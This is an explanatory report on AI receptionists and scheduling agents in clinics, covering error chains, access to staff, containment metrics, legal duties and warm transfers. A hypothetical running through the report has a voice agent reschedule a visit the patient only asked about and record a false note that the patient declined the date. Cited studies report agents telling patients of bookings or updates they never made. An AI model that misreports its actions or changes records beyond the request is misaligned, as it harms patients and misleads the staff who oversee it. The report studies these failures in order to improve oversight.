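# Human Override, Patient Disputes and Accountability in Automated Healthcare Administration

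## How automated systems come to change appointments and records

Healthcare administration is the work that surrounds a consultation, such as answering the phone, booking and moving visits, keeping waiting lists, filing letters and writing up records. Receptionists, schedulers and clerks have long done this by hand or with simple booking programs. In 2025 and 2026, clinics, hospitals and insurers gave more of this work to software built on large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to interpret and produce ordinary language.

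An *automated change* is a change to an appointment, waiting-list entry or record that software makes, or that staff make based on its output. The definition includes staff because a receptionist who rebooks a patient after reading a mistaken call summary affects the patient in the same way as software that rebooks them directly. A vendor usually builds the system, and the *deployer* is the clinic, hospital, insurer or agency that uses it.

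### The systems in use

Patients are most likely to notice the *AI receptionist*, a voice or chat system that answers them in place of a receptionist and takes messages, routes requests or books appointments. Products sold to British practices include Emma and InTouchNow. NHS England's *Virtual (AI) Receptionist Solutions* (2026), a policy statement for general practices, describes the usual installation, in which the practice diverts its number to the supplier or transfers it outright, and the supplier's software answers several calls at once. Newer systems compose each reply instead of following a fixed path of questions as older chatbots do, so *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine* (Adams, Acosta and Rajpurkar, 2025) calls them generative AI voice agents.

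A scheduling agent searches the clinic's calendar and books appointments, often as part of an AI receptionist and without the caller noticing. Sutter Health, a large Californian health system, has announced plans to use such agents, from the vendor Hyro, for voice, chat and text, but the announcement reports no results. Outbound agents place calls themselves. One at UC San Diego Health phones patients before a colonoscopy or upper endoscopy with instructions that draw on their records, and staff review the outcome of the calls. Adams and colleagues also mention Pair Team, a Californian medical group whose agent phones doctors' offices to make appointments for the group's patients.

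Text messages can also lead to changes in appointments and records. Hospitals text people on waiting lists to ask whether they still want their appointment, and a reply of "no" can remove them from the list. iPLATO (2026) sells British practices a messaging system that lets patients book and reschedule from an invitation on their phones. Even simple reminders can prompt patients to request changes. *AI-augmented communication improves HIV PrEP initiation and persistence* describes an HIV-prevention service where clinic staff reported that patients often replied to the automated reminder to confirm or ask for another time.

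Other tools read incoming letters, summarise them and attach the codes that list diagnoses in a patient's record. A mistaken summary can therefore add diabetes to the record of a patient who does not have it. These tools were far more common than voice receptionists in NHS England's *AI in General Practice* (2025), which surveyed suppliers in mid-2025 about roughly 650 practices in the south-east of England. Suppliers reported letter filing and coding at 197 practices, automated recall of patients at 121, and triage and routing at 136, of which only 17 had the InTouchNow voice receptionist. One practice may appear under several headings. The figures are now old, and they are minimums because suppliers answered for about 60% of the products.

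### A hypothetical case

A patient calls a clinic to check the time of a post-operative visit on 3 March. The clinic's voice agent wrongly processes the call as a request to reschedule, moves the visit back six weeks to 14 April, and adds a false note that the patient declined the earlier date. Another patient takes the original slot 20 minutes later.

### From the patient's words to a stored change

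To answer the patient's question, the system recognizes the speech, identifies the patient, infers their intent, applies the scheduling rules, writes the new entry for 14 April to the record and sends a message back.

Speech recognition turns the call into text. The software also has to judge when the caller has finished speaking, and Adams and colleagues describe current methods for this as fragile, causing interruptions and misunderstandings. Very short answers are especially prone to error. In *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026), writing for the vendor Hippocratic AI, give the example of software confusing "no" with "now". They report that a second model, which rechecks one-word replies against the rest of the conversation, cut errors on such replies from 2.4% to 0.2%.

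Background speech can disrupt automated voice systems more than street noise does. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen systems on simulated calls about electricity bills. They completed 38.7% of calls in clean audio, 41.4% with street noise and 8.6% with a television playing. The study deliberately used difficult calls with two to four requests each, so the absolute rates are a poor guide to how the systems would handle a simple enquiry to a clinic. The difficulty of the calls is less likely to explain the sharp drop with the television on.

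The system must next identify the caller. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) examined failed calls in retail, airline and telecoms simulations and found that identification was the main bottleneck. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them out letter by letter. Varied accents lowered completion of the retail tasks by 10 percentage points on average, but by 18 points for one provider and 1 for another. These figures are only indicative because the accents came from speech synthesis. If the system matched a caller to the wrong patient, it would change a stranger's appointment, which is worse than finding no match and leaving the calendar unchanged.

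The software must then infer what the caller wants, and this is where the error occurs in the hypothetical case. The prototype in *Agentic-AI Healthcare* (2025) instructs its model to label each appointment request as "create", "update", "cancel" or "lookup". The patient who asks about 3 March needs a lookup. If the model returns "update", the appointment can end up wrong even when every later step works correctly. The model has no "unclear" label, so it must assign one of the four even when the request is ambiguous.

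Intent also has a clinical side. Adams and colleagues class scheduling as a low-risk task, below reminders and well below medical advice. That seems right for a routine check-up but doubtful for a visit where a surgeon plans to examine a wound. Mukherjee and colleagues found that callers mentioned symptoms in 2.74% of their scheduling calls. In *PatientAgentBench*, a test by Amazon's health AI group, Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues (2026) ran ten models through 1,200 scenarios with simulated patients. The agents often acted on an administrative request without any clinical screening, and the pass rate for triage ranged from 32% for the weakest models to 88% for the strongest. This evidence suggests that the risk depends on the particular appointment, which a single label for all scheduling obscures.

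Scheduling rules decide which slots the agent may offer. Taylor, Huddle and colleagues (2026), consultants at BCG, report in *Transforming the Patient Access Center with AI* that at most health systems nobody manages these rules centrally or documents them consistently. Some are kept in shared spreadsheets and some only in the memory of experienced staff, while the visit types on the booking screen often fail to match those in the record. BCG advises on such projects and has an interest in describing them as hard. Still, in the hypothetical case, if only a scheduler knows the clinic's rule that post-operative visits must not slip by weeks, the agent will find 14 April free and have no rule against offering it. Written rules can also cover what happens when no suitable slot exists. GP Triage (2026), a British vendor, lets each practice set the response, such as sending the request to a duty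 list or asking the patient to ring.

The change is a write to the electronic health record, the database that holds appointments and clinical notes. A language model normally makes this change indirectly, by issuing a structured instruction, or *tool call*, that conventional software carries out. In CareConnect, the prototype in *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* (2026), the system first gives the model the date, the user's authenticated identity and the limits of its task. The model then produces a tool call, which the system validates and executes. Such validation can catch an impossible date or an occupied slot, but it cannot detect that the patient only asked a question. Under the simulated clinic policy in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a cancelled slot becomes available to other patients, which is how the hypothetical patient loses the 3 March slot within 20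 minutes. The note about a declined date is a second write, and a more awkward one because it records the model's misreading as something the patient did.

Finally, the agent's message to the patient may not match the database. Ray and colleagues describe an agent that said it had updated a shipping address when it had made no tool call. In simulations by Vatanparvar and colleagues, the weakest models often fabricated actions like this, while frontier models failed on workflow accuracy in only 1–3% of cases. Mukherjee and colleagues report that Hippocratic AI's deployed system told patients of a booking that did not exist in 0.49% of audited scheduling interactions. The rate was 0.13% once a checker compared the agent's claims with the scheduler during the call. Later checks found the remaining cases within minutes, in time for staff to call back. These are the vendor's own figures, though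 they come from real calls.

Callers are unlikely to notice these errors. In a study by Meyer and colleagues, 54.2% of the calls in which simulated callers said they had got what they wanted had in fact failed. The scheduler check would also miss the hypothetical error, because the agent's statement and the database both have 14 April. A read-back might catch it, with the agent stating the proposed change and waiting for a yes before writing it to the database. Mukherjee and colleagues describe a system that follows such a rule, storing names, telephone numbers and dates only after the patient has confirmed them.

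### Three levels of authority

How far an error spreads depends on what the deployer allows the software to do. At the lowest level, the system takes a message and staff do the rest. OneAdvanced's *Virtual Medical Receptionist*, for instance, transcribes a telephone call into the kind of request a patient could have typed online. At the middle level, the system proposes a change and a member of staff approves it. The simulated clinic in *τ-Emotion-Bench* has a "pending approval" status for this. At the highest level, the system makes the change itself, and staff may learn of it only when somebody complains.

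Some deployments fall between the levels. *Artificial intelligence machine learning-driven outpatient appointment management*, a qualitative study, describes hospital staff who, informed by the software, telephoned patients in selected clinics to confirm that they would attend. One staff member doubted that the calls helped, because by the time a patient said they weren't coming, it was almost too late to fill the slot.

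There are documented deployments at the highest level. Horton (2025), in *AI cloud and CMS how digital tools are rewiring UK healthcare*, reports on an AI receptionist from Wildix and RoboReception that "books appointments, updates records and escalates calls when needed" at 65 dental practices. It had answered more than 50,000 calls since May 2025 "with zero misses", meaning that no call went unanswered. The trade-press article gives no figure for wrong bookings, which is the figure that matters here. Hippocratic AI, whose agent also books through tool calls, has published an error rate.

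Vendors also claim that products used in British general practice can change appointments. X-on says in *GP appointment booking made simple for all* that patients can book, amend or cancel through its Surgery Assist software, which checks their identity and shows live availability from the practice's record system. Wavenet, a reseller of InTouchNow, advertises that the product cancels and rearranges appointments during the call without reception staff picking up. NHS England had classified InTouchNow under triage and routing. A product's name or category is therefore a poor guide to what it can change, and a patient or regulator has to ask which functions each practice has switched on. The risk depends on the product's level of authority and also on whether a model has to guess what the patient means, which it does not when the patient changes the calendar by tapping a date on a screen.

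### The neurology practice study

*Artificial Intelligence-Driven Call Center Operations in a High-Volume Neurology Practice* (Espinosa, Espinosa and Espinosa, 2026) gives the fullest account of an AI receptionist at a single clinic. The practice, in Boca Raton, Florida, has three neurologists and four advanced practice providers and receives 400 to 500 calls a day. In March 2026 it began forwarding all its calls to a platform called Freed Front Desk, which recorded callers' details and insurance, answered routine questions and sent each request to the front desk, the clinical team or billing.

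Espinosa and colleagues list "Appointment Scheduling: Yes" among the platform's functions. However, they state in the methods section that the platform was not directly integrated with the health record or practice management system for autonomous scheduling, and that staff completed the bookings. The second description is more specific, and it places the practice at the message-taking level.

The study compares the 90 days before the change (December 2025 to February 2026) with 86 days after it (March to May). The queue of unresolved messages fell from more than 500 to fewer than 10, and the share of requests resolved on the same day rose from under 50% to over 90%. Espinosa and colleagues estimate that the practice saves about $216,500 a year in labour, compared with employing the eight call-centre staff they believe it would otherwise need.

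A drop in the queue of that size is unlikely to be noise, but its cause is less certain because the study has no comparison practice. The paper argues that using periods of nearly equal length reduces seasonal effects, but equal length does not correct for comparing winter with spring. The data for the second period came from the vendor's dashboard. At 400 to 500 calls a day, the platform should have handled well over 20,000 calls even if only weekdays count, yet the study reports 5,484 "communication encounters", which it defines as calls or message threads. The paper does not explain the difference.

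The study offers almost no evidence on whether appointments were correct. Espinosa and colleagues did not link the calls to scheduling data, so they cannot tell how many requests ended in a completed visit. They identified no harm from the system but call for larger studies with formal safety measures. They also reviewed 837 calls, of which 45.2% concerned appointments, and projected that full integration would let software handle 60–70% of the appointment calls without a person. The software would then change appointments itself instead of taking messages for staff. The queue would presumably stay short, but staff would no longer be able to catch a misheard request before it changed the calendar.

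### Putting the hypothetical case right

People at the clinic might speak of "fixing" the patient's appointment, but the word covers several acts, and one can succeed while another fails.

- **Override:** a receptionist sees the agent's move to 14 April and stops it or puts another date in its place.
- **Reversal:** the clinic undoes the move in the software so that the entry for 3 March stands again, which the other patient's booking now obstructs.
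- **Restoration:** the clinic gives the patient the position that he or she would have held without the error, for example by opening an extra slot on 3 March.
- **Amendment:** staff correct the note that the patient declined the earlier date, normally in a way that leaves the original wording traceable.
- **Dispute:** the patient tells the clinic that he or she never asked for the change, and the clinic owes an answer.

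## Reaching a person instead of the automated system

Every remedy in the hypothetical case starts with the patient telling a member of staff that the 14 April appointment is wrong. The obvious way is to ring the clinic, but the voice agent that moved the appointment will answer again. *Access to a person* means a patient can get past the automated system to a member of staff who can deal with the request.

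A clinic may offer patients the option of speaking to a person without many of them being able to use it. The option is *formal* if the clinic lets callers ask for a person, and *usable* if callers also know they can ask, the system understands the request, and somebody picks up. The Post reported that one surgery introducing an AI receptionist promised patients could speak to a real person "when needed". That option is formal, but patients still have to find out who decides when they need a person and what they must say to get one.

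Some callers struggle to make themselves understood whatever the clinic's policy. STAMMA, a British charity for people who stammer, quotes a patient who gets cut off "because I can't speak quick enough or the auto machine doesn't understand me". In its 2023 poll of over 6,000 UK adults, 1.8% said they stammered, which the charity calculates is an average of 75 adult patients per surgery. Reaching a person does not always help. Another patient told STAMMA that they hung up after hearing laughter at the other end, then waited two weeks before going to a walk-in clinic.

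### Emma in English GP surgeries

Much of the evidence on usable access concerns Emma, an AI receptionist that QuantumLoopAI sells to general practitioner (GP) surgeries, where patients in England usually first seek care. NDTV reported that Emma reaches around one million patients.

Emma answers at once, asks why the patient is ringing and lets the patient reply in ordinary words. It then asks further questions, usually including name, date of birth and address, and sends the surgery a written request. A member of staff reads the request and decides what happens next. In *Dear AI EMMA -You're fired!*, the journalist Rory Cellan-Jones describes watching this at the Gordon House surgery in West London. A senior receptionist read the transcript of a call from a man in his late 70s, decided he needed to be seen fairly soon, rang him and booked an appointment for a couple of days later.

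Used this way, Emma takes messages and changes no appointments, but the company advertises more. QuantumLoop Technologies' *EMMA AI*, its entry on a British government purchasing site, lists "automated triage and acuity assessment", which means sorting patients by urgency. A senior GP at Gordon House told Cellan-Jones that he did not think any AI tool was ready to do that. The complaints below therefore come mostly from a fairly mild arrangement, in which a person still sees the request if the patient gets to the end of the call. If the software also books appointments, as in the hypothetical case, a patient who can't reach a person is stuck with whatever it has done.

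The fullest account of patients' experience is Healthwatch Doncaster's *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026). Healthwatch is a network of local bodies that collect patients' views of health and care services. Over six months, the Doncaster branch approached surgeries, practice managers, receptionists and patients across South Yorkshire, and added complaints that people brought to it unprompted. It classes this method as "general feedback". It listed only problems that more than one person raised at more than one surgery, so the report is good evidence of the ways in which access fails. The report is almost no evidence of how often access fails, because it gives no count of the patients or surgeries consulted and warns that people tend to make contact when something has gone wrong.

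Healthwatch Doncaster describes four surgeries, two of which kept their systems. One adopted its system because patients complained most often, in every survey, that they couldn't get through on the phone. Healthwatch advised against the purchase but now reports that the system is going well. The other, in Barnsley, has run a system longer than any other surgery Healthwatch found. Staff morale there "went through the floor" at first, and the local accent caused real trouble. The practice manager wanted to stop, but six months in she said she would do it again.

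A surgery in Sheffield switched off its automated system because it did not work for patients. The fourth surgery had adopted Emma, an automated phone system, because it was losing receptionists faster than it could replace them. Patients who could not use Emma began arriving before the doors opened at eight and took the same-day appointments, leaving none for people who had answered Emma's questions on the phone. Both groups abused the receptionists. The surgery then stopped same-day booking in person, which had been the only method that worked for patients who could not manage the phone. It has since turned Emma off but still cannot keep its staff.

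Gordon House also gave up on Emma, the automated system that answered its phones. Its receptionists had been answering 350 to 400 calls a day, and five of its six most recent recruits had left. Emma ended the rush at 8 a.m., when 25 people would ring at once. But it changed one patient's name from Peter to "Pizza", and when patients asked for medication it did not ask which one, so staff had to ring back to find out.

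Healthwatch Doncaster concludes that the system's success depends largely on the surgery's own work. In the surgeries that did well, somebody read the system's output, spotted errors, asked the supplier for changes and checked them, which Healthwatch thinks is realistically a full-time job. The Gordon House case makes this conclusion less certain, because that practice had consulted others that were happy with Emma, set up a trial number and trained its staff. Cellan-Jones does not say whether anyone there kept correcting the system in the way Healthwatch describes. With so few surgeries, nobody can separate the effect of good management from that of patients' ages and accents.

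Accounts of the cost also conflict. One practice manager told Healthwatch that the system cost as much as a full-time employee, and that she would have preferred the employee. Another surgery told its patients that it cost more than a receptionist. Neither surgery had cut a reception post. *AI-powered reception* (2025), a conference listing for the product, advertises savings of "up to 80%" on phone handling. The surgeries and the listing could both be right if the 80% covers only the time staff spend on calls.

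### Who gets stuck, and who prefers it

The best-known complaint comes from Judith Butterfield, a 71-year-old in South Yorkshire recovering from a stroke, who spoke to the BBC. According to Digital Trends, the stroke had left her speech fragmented and affected her right side, and Emma repeatedly failed to understand her when she tried to book an appointment. It also asked her to stop using speakerphone, which she relied on because she could grip the phone with only one hand. After several attempts, she registered with a different practice. Her old surgery has since withdrawn the system.

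Other patients in the area had similar trouble. The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea* quotes Healthwatch Rotherham's finding that Emma "does not respond well to variations in speech such as regional accents". One patient told Healthwatch Rotherham that they hung up and didn't bother to book. In Healthwatch Rotherham's *You said, we did* (2026), a relative describes an elderly mother as "excluded" because she does not know how to use the system.

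Accent was also the most common complaint in Doncaster. One patient called four times and could not get her answers across. When Emma fails to understand a word, it may ask the caller to spell it, sometimes with the phonetic alphabet ("M for Mike"). This is reasonable because a misheard medicine could put a patient at risk, but few people can spell their medication. Emma most often asks this of callers with strong accents or names that are uncommon in English. Older patients said they were afraid of giving a wrong answer and losing the call.

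Many patients, especially younger ones, like the system. They say what they need, avoid the queue and get on with their day until somebody contacts them. A woman who works with Healthwatch Doncaster said she would rather not talk to anyone, as long as a real person deals with the request afterwards. Digital Watch's *AI receptionist begins work at UK GP surgery* reports that staff at a North Lincolnshire practice contact most patients within hours, although Emma has got some dates of birth wrong. Removing the software to help Butterfield would make access worse for these patients, which is a reason to fix the route to a person before abandoning the system.

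Responding to the criticism, QuantumLoopAI said that it trains Emma on a wide range of accents and dialects, that the system supports 17 languages, and that more than 90% of patients report an improvement. The Next Web, which published the response, does not say how many patients the company asked or how it chose them. A survey of people who completed a call would miss everyone who hung up, as well as Butterfield, who left. The company also said that callers can ask for a member of staff at any time. This is consistent with patients' accounts, because a surgery can decide how many times callers have to ask.

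### The settings a surgery controls

Healthwatch Doncaster's greatest surprise was how much of patients' experience came from settings that the surgery had chosen, or had left as they were because nobody knew it could change them. In its purchasing-site entry, QuantumLoop Technologies confirms that practice managers can adjust routing rules and "escalation thresholds", the points at which the system hands a call to staff. Four settings bear on access:

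- **The number of requests.** The surgery sets how many times a caller must ask before Emma transfers the call. Suppliers told Healthwatch plainly that they can adjust it.
- **The trigger words.** Certain phrases can bring an immediate transfer. Healthwatch's examples are asking for reception, needing to book a follow-up and saying that the surgery asked the patient to ring back.
- **Callers without a smartphone or internet.** Some systems deal with a call by texting a link, which is useless to these patients. Saying so at the start of the call does not automatically bring a person, but the surgery can set the system so that it does. Most surgeries had never checked.
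- **Language.** The system can hold the conversation in other languages and give the doctor an account in English. At one surgery, nobody knew whether a patient had ever used the function.

A clinic whose software can change bookings would want another trigger phrase, such as "my appointment is wrong". Without one, the agent in the hypothetical case may treat the patient's complaint as a new request to reschedule and offer dates later than 14 April.

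A *bypass list* contains telephone numbers whose calls go straight to a person, never to the automated system. Surgeries also call it the vulnerable patients list or the VIP list. Patients on it don't have to know a trigger word or speak clearly to a machine, because their calls are routed by telephone number alone. Practice managers told Healthwatch that the list was one of the most valuable things they had. It presumably fails when a patient rings from somebody else's phone.

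Few patients know that the list exists. Healthwatch has handled complaints about vulnerable people who were already on it, because nobody had told them or their worried relatives that they were. Some surgeries accept requests to join only by email or online form, so a patient who wants to avoid a digital system has to use one first. A relative can also ask on the patient's behalf. Surgeries could add patients without waiting for a request when their records mention a stroke, a severe stammer or dementia.

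### Containment and the callers who give up

Companies that run call centres often judge automated systems by the *containment rate*, the share of contacts that end without reaching a member of staff:

containment rate = contacts that end without reaching staff ÷ all contacts that the system answers

The containment rate counts a patient who gave up the same way as one who got an appointment. Suppose a system answers 1,000 calls and passes 250 to staff. Of the other 750 callers, 600 leave a usable request, 100 hang up in frustration and 50 leave a message too garbled to act on. The containment rate is 75%, although the software served only 60% of the callers. If the surgery now makes patients ask three times for a person instead of once, and 50 more of them hang up before the third request, containment rises to 80% even though 50 fewer people get help.

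Repeated calls inflate the rate further. The Doncaster patient's four failed calls would count as four contained contacts. A contained call may still leave work for staff, as when the Gordon House receptionists had to ring patients back to ask which medicine they wanted.

A woman in serious pain told Healthwatch Doncaster that an app had offered her an appointment in a week's time. She needed help that day, so she phoned the surgery, where the automated system misunderstood her, repeated itself and left her in tears. When she described her symptoms, it told her to go to the emergency department, and she hung up. Healthwatch points out that the surgery's figures count her call as answered. Patients who change surgery are just as hard to spot in the data, because they drop out of the complaints figures.

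QuantumLoop's dashboard reports abandoned and missed calls, forwarded calls and the rate of repeat callers. Call centres usually define an abandoned call as one in which the caller hangs up before anyone answers. Emma answers within three rings, so hardly any calls could count as abandoned by that definition, and the company does not say whether it also counts people who hang up partway through. The repeat-caller rate is more promising, since a patient who rings four times in a morning has probably not got what they wanted.

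The standards that buyers ask for do little to help patients reach a person, because they measure whether the software is available, and it was available throughout the call that ended in tears. NHS North East London (2026), a regional health board, advised practices to seek assurance on service standards such as 99.9% uptime during surgery hours. QuantumLoop guarantees 99.9% availability each month.

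Measured containment rates from health systems are hard to find. The Florida neurology practice offered only a projection, and Sutter Health has reported no results. QuantumLoop states only that "a small proportion of calls" go to practice staff. To interpret even a precise figure, a patient or regulator would also need to know what share of callers hung up partway and what share called again or came to the desk soon afterwards.

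### Whether one request should be enough

Some clinicians told Healthwatch Doncaster that patients should only have to ask for a person once. The argument for this has four premises.

1. A caller who asks for a person often knows something that the system does not, such as that the conversation is going badly or that an earlier booking was wrong.
2. The software cannot reliably tell callers who need a person from callers who would merely prefer one.
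3. Making callers repeat the request selects those who are persistent and speak clearly, which has little to do with need.
4. Refusing a caller who needs a person does more harm than transferring one who does not.

If all four hold, the system should act on the first request.

The hypothetical case illustrates the first premise well, because only the patient knows that the new date and the note in the record are wrong. The premise is weaker for people who ask for a person out of habit before trying the system. Senator Ruben Gallego, who has sponsored a bill on the subject, asked CBS News who hasn't pressed zero repeatedly to skip an automated system. The simulated-patient tests described earlier support the second premise, since the weakest models failed most triage scenarios. The third premise seems to me the most secure, because a patient who stammers or fears being cut off will give up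 sooner than a confident caller with a trivial question.

Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise, because a needless transfer makes other patients wait longer. At Gordon House, patients learned how to force Emma to put them through, and the practice told Cellan-Jones that "the queues built back up again". The people in those queues may be as ill as the patients who bypassed Emma. In a letter on a Californian customer service bill, a business coalition adds that fixed deadlines could push employees to put speed before care, and that services often need to deal with urgent matters before routine ones (CalChamber, 2026). The coalition speaks for companies that would bear the cost of the bill, but its point about urgency applies more strongly to a surgery than to a shop.

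This objection concerns how soon staff can answer and gives a surgery no reason to ignore the request. The system could accept the first request, tell the caller roughly how long the wait will be, and offer a place in the queue or a callback. Staff could then take urgent callers first. Some people who asked out of habit would probably return to the software once they heard that the wait for a person was 20 minutes. Refusing the request does not remove the demand, as the South Yorkshire surgeries found when calls fell and patients crowded the front desks instead.

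Patients should therefore have to ask only once to get a place in a staffed queue or a call back. Many surgeries cannot recruit enough receptionists to immediately transfer everyone who asks. It is uncertain how much longer the queues would become, because Gordon House is a single surgery and published no figures on its transfers.

### Duties in England

The Equality Act 2010 requires surgeries in England to make reasonable adjustments for disabled patients. An obvious adjustment for Butterfield would have been to put her number on the bypass list.

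Under the more specific Accessible Information Standard, NHS England requires providers of health and adult social care to identify, record, flag, share, meet and review people's information and communication needs. The NHS Standards Directory's *Accessible Information* (2025) gives the standard's legal basis as section 250 of the Health and Social Care Act 2012. RDaSH, an NHS trust, explains that meeting a need includes "ensuring individuals can contact and communicate with the service effectively". An AI receptionist that cannot understand a patient after a stroke is hard to reconcile with that unless the surgery provides another route. A flag on the patient's record helps only if the telephone system acts on it, and the bypass list is a simple way to ensure that it does.

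Enforcement is weak. RNIB, the charity for blind and partially sighted people, complains that the 2025 version of the standard is still not "mandatory" and wants the government to make it so under the Health and Care Act 2022. In a ministerial answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament's *Health Services*, the government said that whoever commissions the service is responsible for monitoring, and that the Care Quality Commission, which inspects providers, does not assure compliance. According to Healthwatch Doncaster, the local integrated care board, which plans NHS services in the area, cannot order a surgery to adopt or switch off one of these systems. Patients whose only difficulty is a strong Yorkshire accent have even less protection, because an accent is not a disability.

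Healthwatch also interprets the law as requiring surgeries to involve patients before introducing such a system. None of the surgeries it describes at the start of its account had consulted any patients.

### Duties in the United States

California's AB 3030, which deals directly with health care, requires health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to produce patient communications to include a disclaimer and clear instructions for contacting a human (California Legislature, 2024). The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) lists the rule as existing law, under section 1339.75 of the Health and Safety Code. The rule covers written or verbal communications "pertaining to patient clinical information", so a message that only gives an appointment time appears to fall outside it. If the agent in the hypothetical case had also told the patient how to care for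 the wound, that part of the call would probably be covered. Even then, the rule guarantees only that the patient is told how to reach someone, which is one of the conditions for usable access.

A newer Californian law, AB 1609, comes closer to establishing a right to reach a person but excludes hospitals. The Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026), the bill's author, argued that delays in reaching a representative can affect access to medications and health care. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee likewise listed health care among the areas where "chatbot purgatory", an endless loop of automated replies, is particularly harmful. The governor signed the bill on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

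The final text, reproduced in the legislative tracker GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), applies to private businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. When a customer asks for a person during business hours, the business need only make a good-faith effort to provide one within 15 minutes or an appointment for a call within one business day. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for an initial violation and $10,000 for each later one.

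The law firm Fox Rothschild's *California AB 1609 Requires Large Businesses To Disclose AI Customer Service Bots* (2026) summarises the exemption as covering hospitals "in connection with providing patient care". The exemption's text is broader and names appointment scheduling, registration, referrals and billing. Because it exempts hospitals specifically, a large medical group without a hospital licence would seem to remain subject to the law. A small clinic would fall below the revenue threshold.

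New York City has proposed a rule that also addresses the counting problem. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* reports that businesses would have to let customers reach a person in a single step, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent", and give an estimated wait. They would also have to keep logs for three years showing whether each automated contact offered a transfer, whether the customer used it and what happened next. These logs would let a clinic separate callers who never wanted a person from those who asked for one and did not get one. The proposal refers to merchants, and it is unclear whether it would cover medical practices.

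At the federal level, the US Senate's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025) would go furthest. A business using AI for customer service would have to disclose this at the start of each communication and, on request, "immediately transfer" the customer to a human agent in the United States. The bill makes no allowance for a queue. It defines a business as an organisation established at least partly to make a profit, which would probably exclude non-profit hospitals.

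The bill is not law. GovInfo's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025) records the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 July 2025. The House version was introduced that August, and the tracker wtfvote.us lists no step after its referral to committees.

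## Warm transfer: passing the patient and the facts to staff

A patient who gets past the voice agent still depends on what the receptionist knows. If the receptionist sees only an appointment on 14 April and a note that the patient declined an earlier date, the complaint will sound like a change of mind.

A *warm transfer* passes the caller to a person who already knows who is calling, what they want and what the system has done. A *cold transfer* passes the caller to a person or queue without that information, so the caller has to start again. With a *callback*, the call ends and staff ring back later. With *message-taking*, the system records a request and staff decide how to deal with it, as at the Florida neurology practice. A receptionist who reads the details before calling back can be as well informed as one who takes a warm transfer.

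Performance figures can hide these differences. *SCOPE* (2026), a paper on turning written policies into checkable rules, includes a test of whether a customer-service reply connects the user with a human. A live transfer, a support ticket and a promise that somebody will be in touch all pass, but giving out a phone number fails. A clinic using this test would count a patient who was promised a call and never received it as a success, the same as a patient who was transferred to a scheduler.

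### From the trigger to somebody taking charge

A caller's request, a fixed rule or the software's own estimate that its confidence is low can trigger a transfer. Adams and colleagues want either life-threatening symptoms or uncertainty to bring in a clinician automatically. A complaint about a change the software has already made should also go straight to staff.

The system then has to choose a recipient who can fix the problem. Taylor and colleagues report that many health systems bar call-centre staff from booking a significant share of visit types, because practices prefer to control their own schedules. A call-centre agent might understand the hypothetical patient's complaint and still be unable to open a slot on 3 March. The agent would have to contact the clinic, and Taylor and colleagues add that clinics don't always answer. The system should therefore transfer the patient directly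 to the surgical clinic's scheduler, or to a nurse if there is any mention of trouble with the wound.

The scheduler should receive the briefing before speaking to the patient. The system then tells the patient who is about to speak and tells the scheduler who is on the line, and it stays on the call until the scheduler answers.

The scheduler's first job is to check the briefing with the patient, and an open question works better than a leading one. "What date were you expecting?" lets the patient answer 3 March, but a patient asked "You'd like to change your appointment on 14 April?" may just say yes and leave the error uncorrected.

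The scheduler then accepts responsibility by telling the patient, "I'll sort this out", and entering their own name against the request. If the software marks a transfer as complete when the phone starts ringing, nobody is responsible for the request until the scheduler accepts it.

If nobody picks up within a set time, the system should try a second person, and then offer a callback at a stated time from a named member of staff, with the briefing attached. It should not send the patient back to the opening greeting or make any more changes to the appointment. If the disputed slot is still free, the software can hold it while the patient waits. The 3 March slot stayed free for 20 minutes, so a hold placed during the original call would have saved it.

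### What the briefing must contain

A useful briefing covers the patient's identity and how the system verified it, the request in the patient's own words, the changes already made, the changes still pending, anything uncertain, and the urgency. Suppose the voice agent moved the appointment at 10:05 and the patient rang back at 10:40 after receiving a text about 14 April. The scheduler might see this:

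| Item | Briefing at 10:40 |
|---|---|
| Identity | Name and date of birth match the record. The call comes from the mobile number on file. |
| Request | "I only rang to check the time. I never asked to move it." |
| Changes made | 10:05: the voice agent moved the post-operative visit from 3 March to 14 April and added a note that the patient declined 3 March. 10:25: another patient booked the 3 March slot. |
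| Changes pending | A letter confirming 14 April goes out at 17:00 unless staff stop it. |
| Uncertainty | The agent treated the first call as a request to reschedule. The patient disputes this. Nobody has checked the recording. |
| Urgency | The visit is now six weeks later than planned. The agent has not asked about symptoms. Do not confirm 14 April until a clinician agrees to the delay. |

How the patient's identity was verified matters because a scheduler who trusts a bad match will open a stranger's record. The times and changes should come from the audit trail, the stored log of who or what altered an entry, rather than from the model's account of the call.

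Vendors' briefings to staff can leave out the changes the software has already made, which matter most here. According to Assort Health's *Automate Patient Phone Calls* (2026), the company's "Warm Handoff" gives staff the patient's identity, complaint details, insurance status, triage notes and "emotion signals", but the list does not include such changes. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025), a design proposal for software agents in general, comes closer. It would pass on the full conversation, the initial request, any partial results, the state of the task when the agent failed, and the reason for the handover.

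Assort Health also promises that the patient "never repeats their story". Someone who has already explained the problem twice would welcome that, but a safe transfer still requires some repetition. The scheduler has to hear the central fact, that the patient never asked for a new date, directly from the patient, because no one else knows it.

### How a wrong summary passes the error on

Suppose the software writes the scheduler a shorter briefing: "Patient wants to change 14 April appointment. Previously declined 3 March. Not urgent." It reads well and agrees with the record. A busy scheduler may take that agreement as confirmation, although the briefing and the note in the record both come from the same misreading of the first call. The scheduler then repeats the software's mistake and offers the next free date after 14 April.

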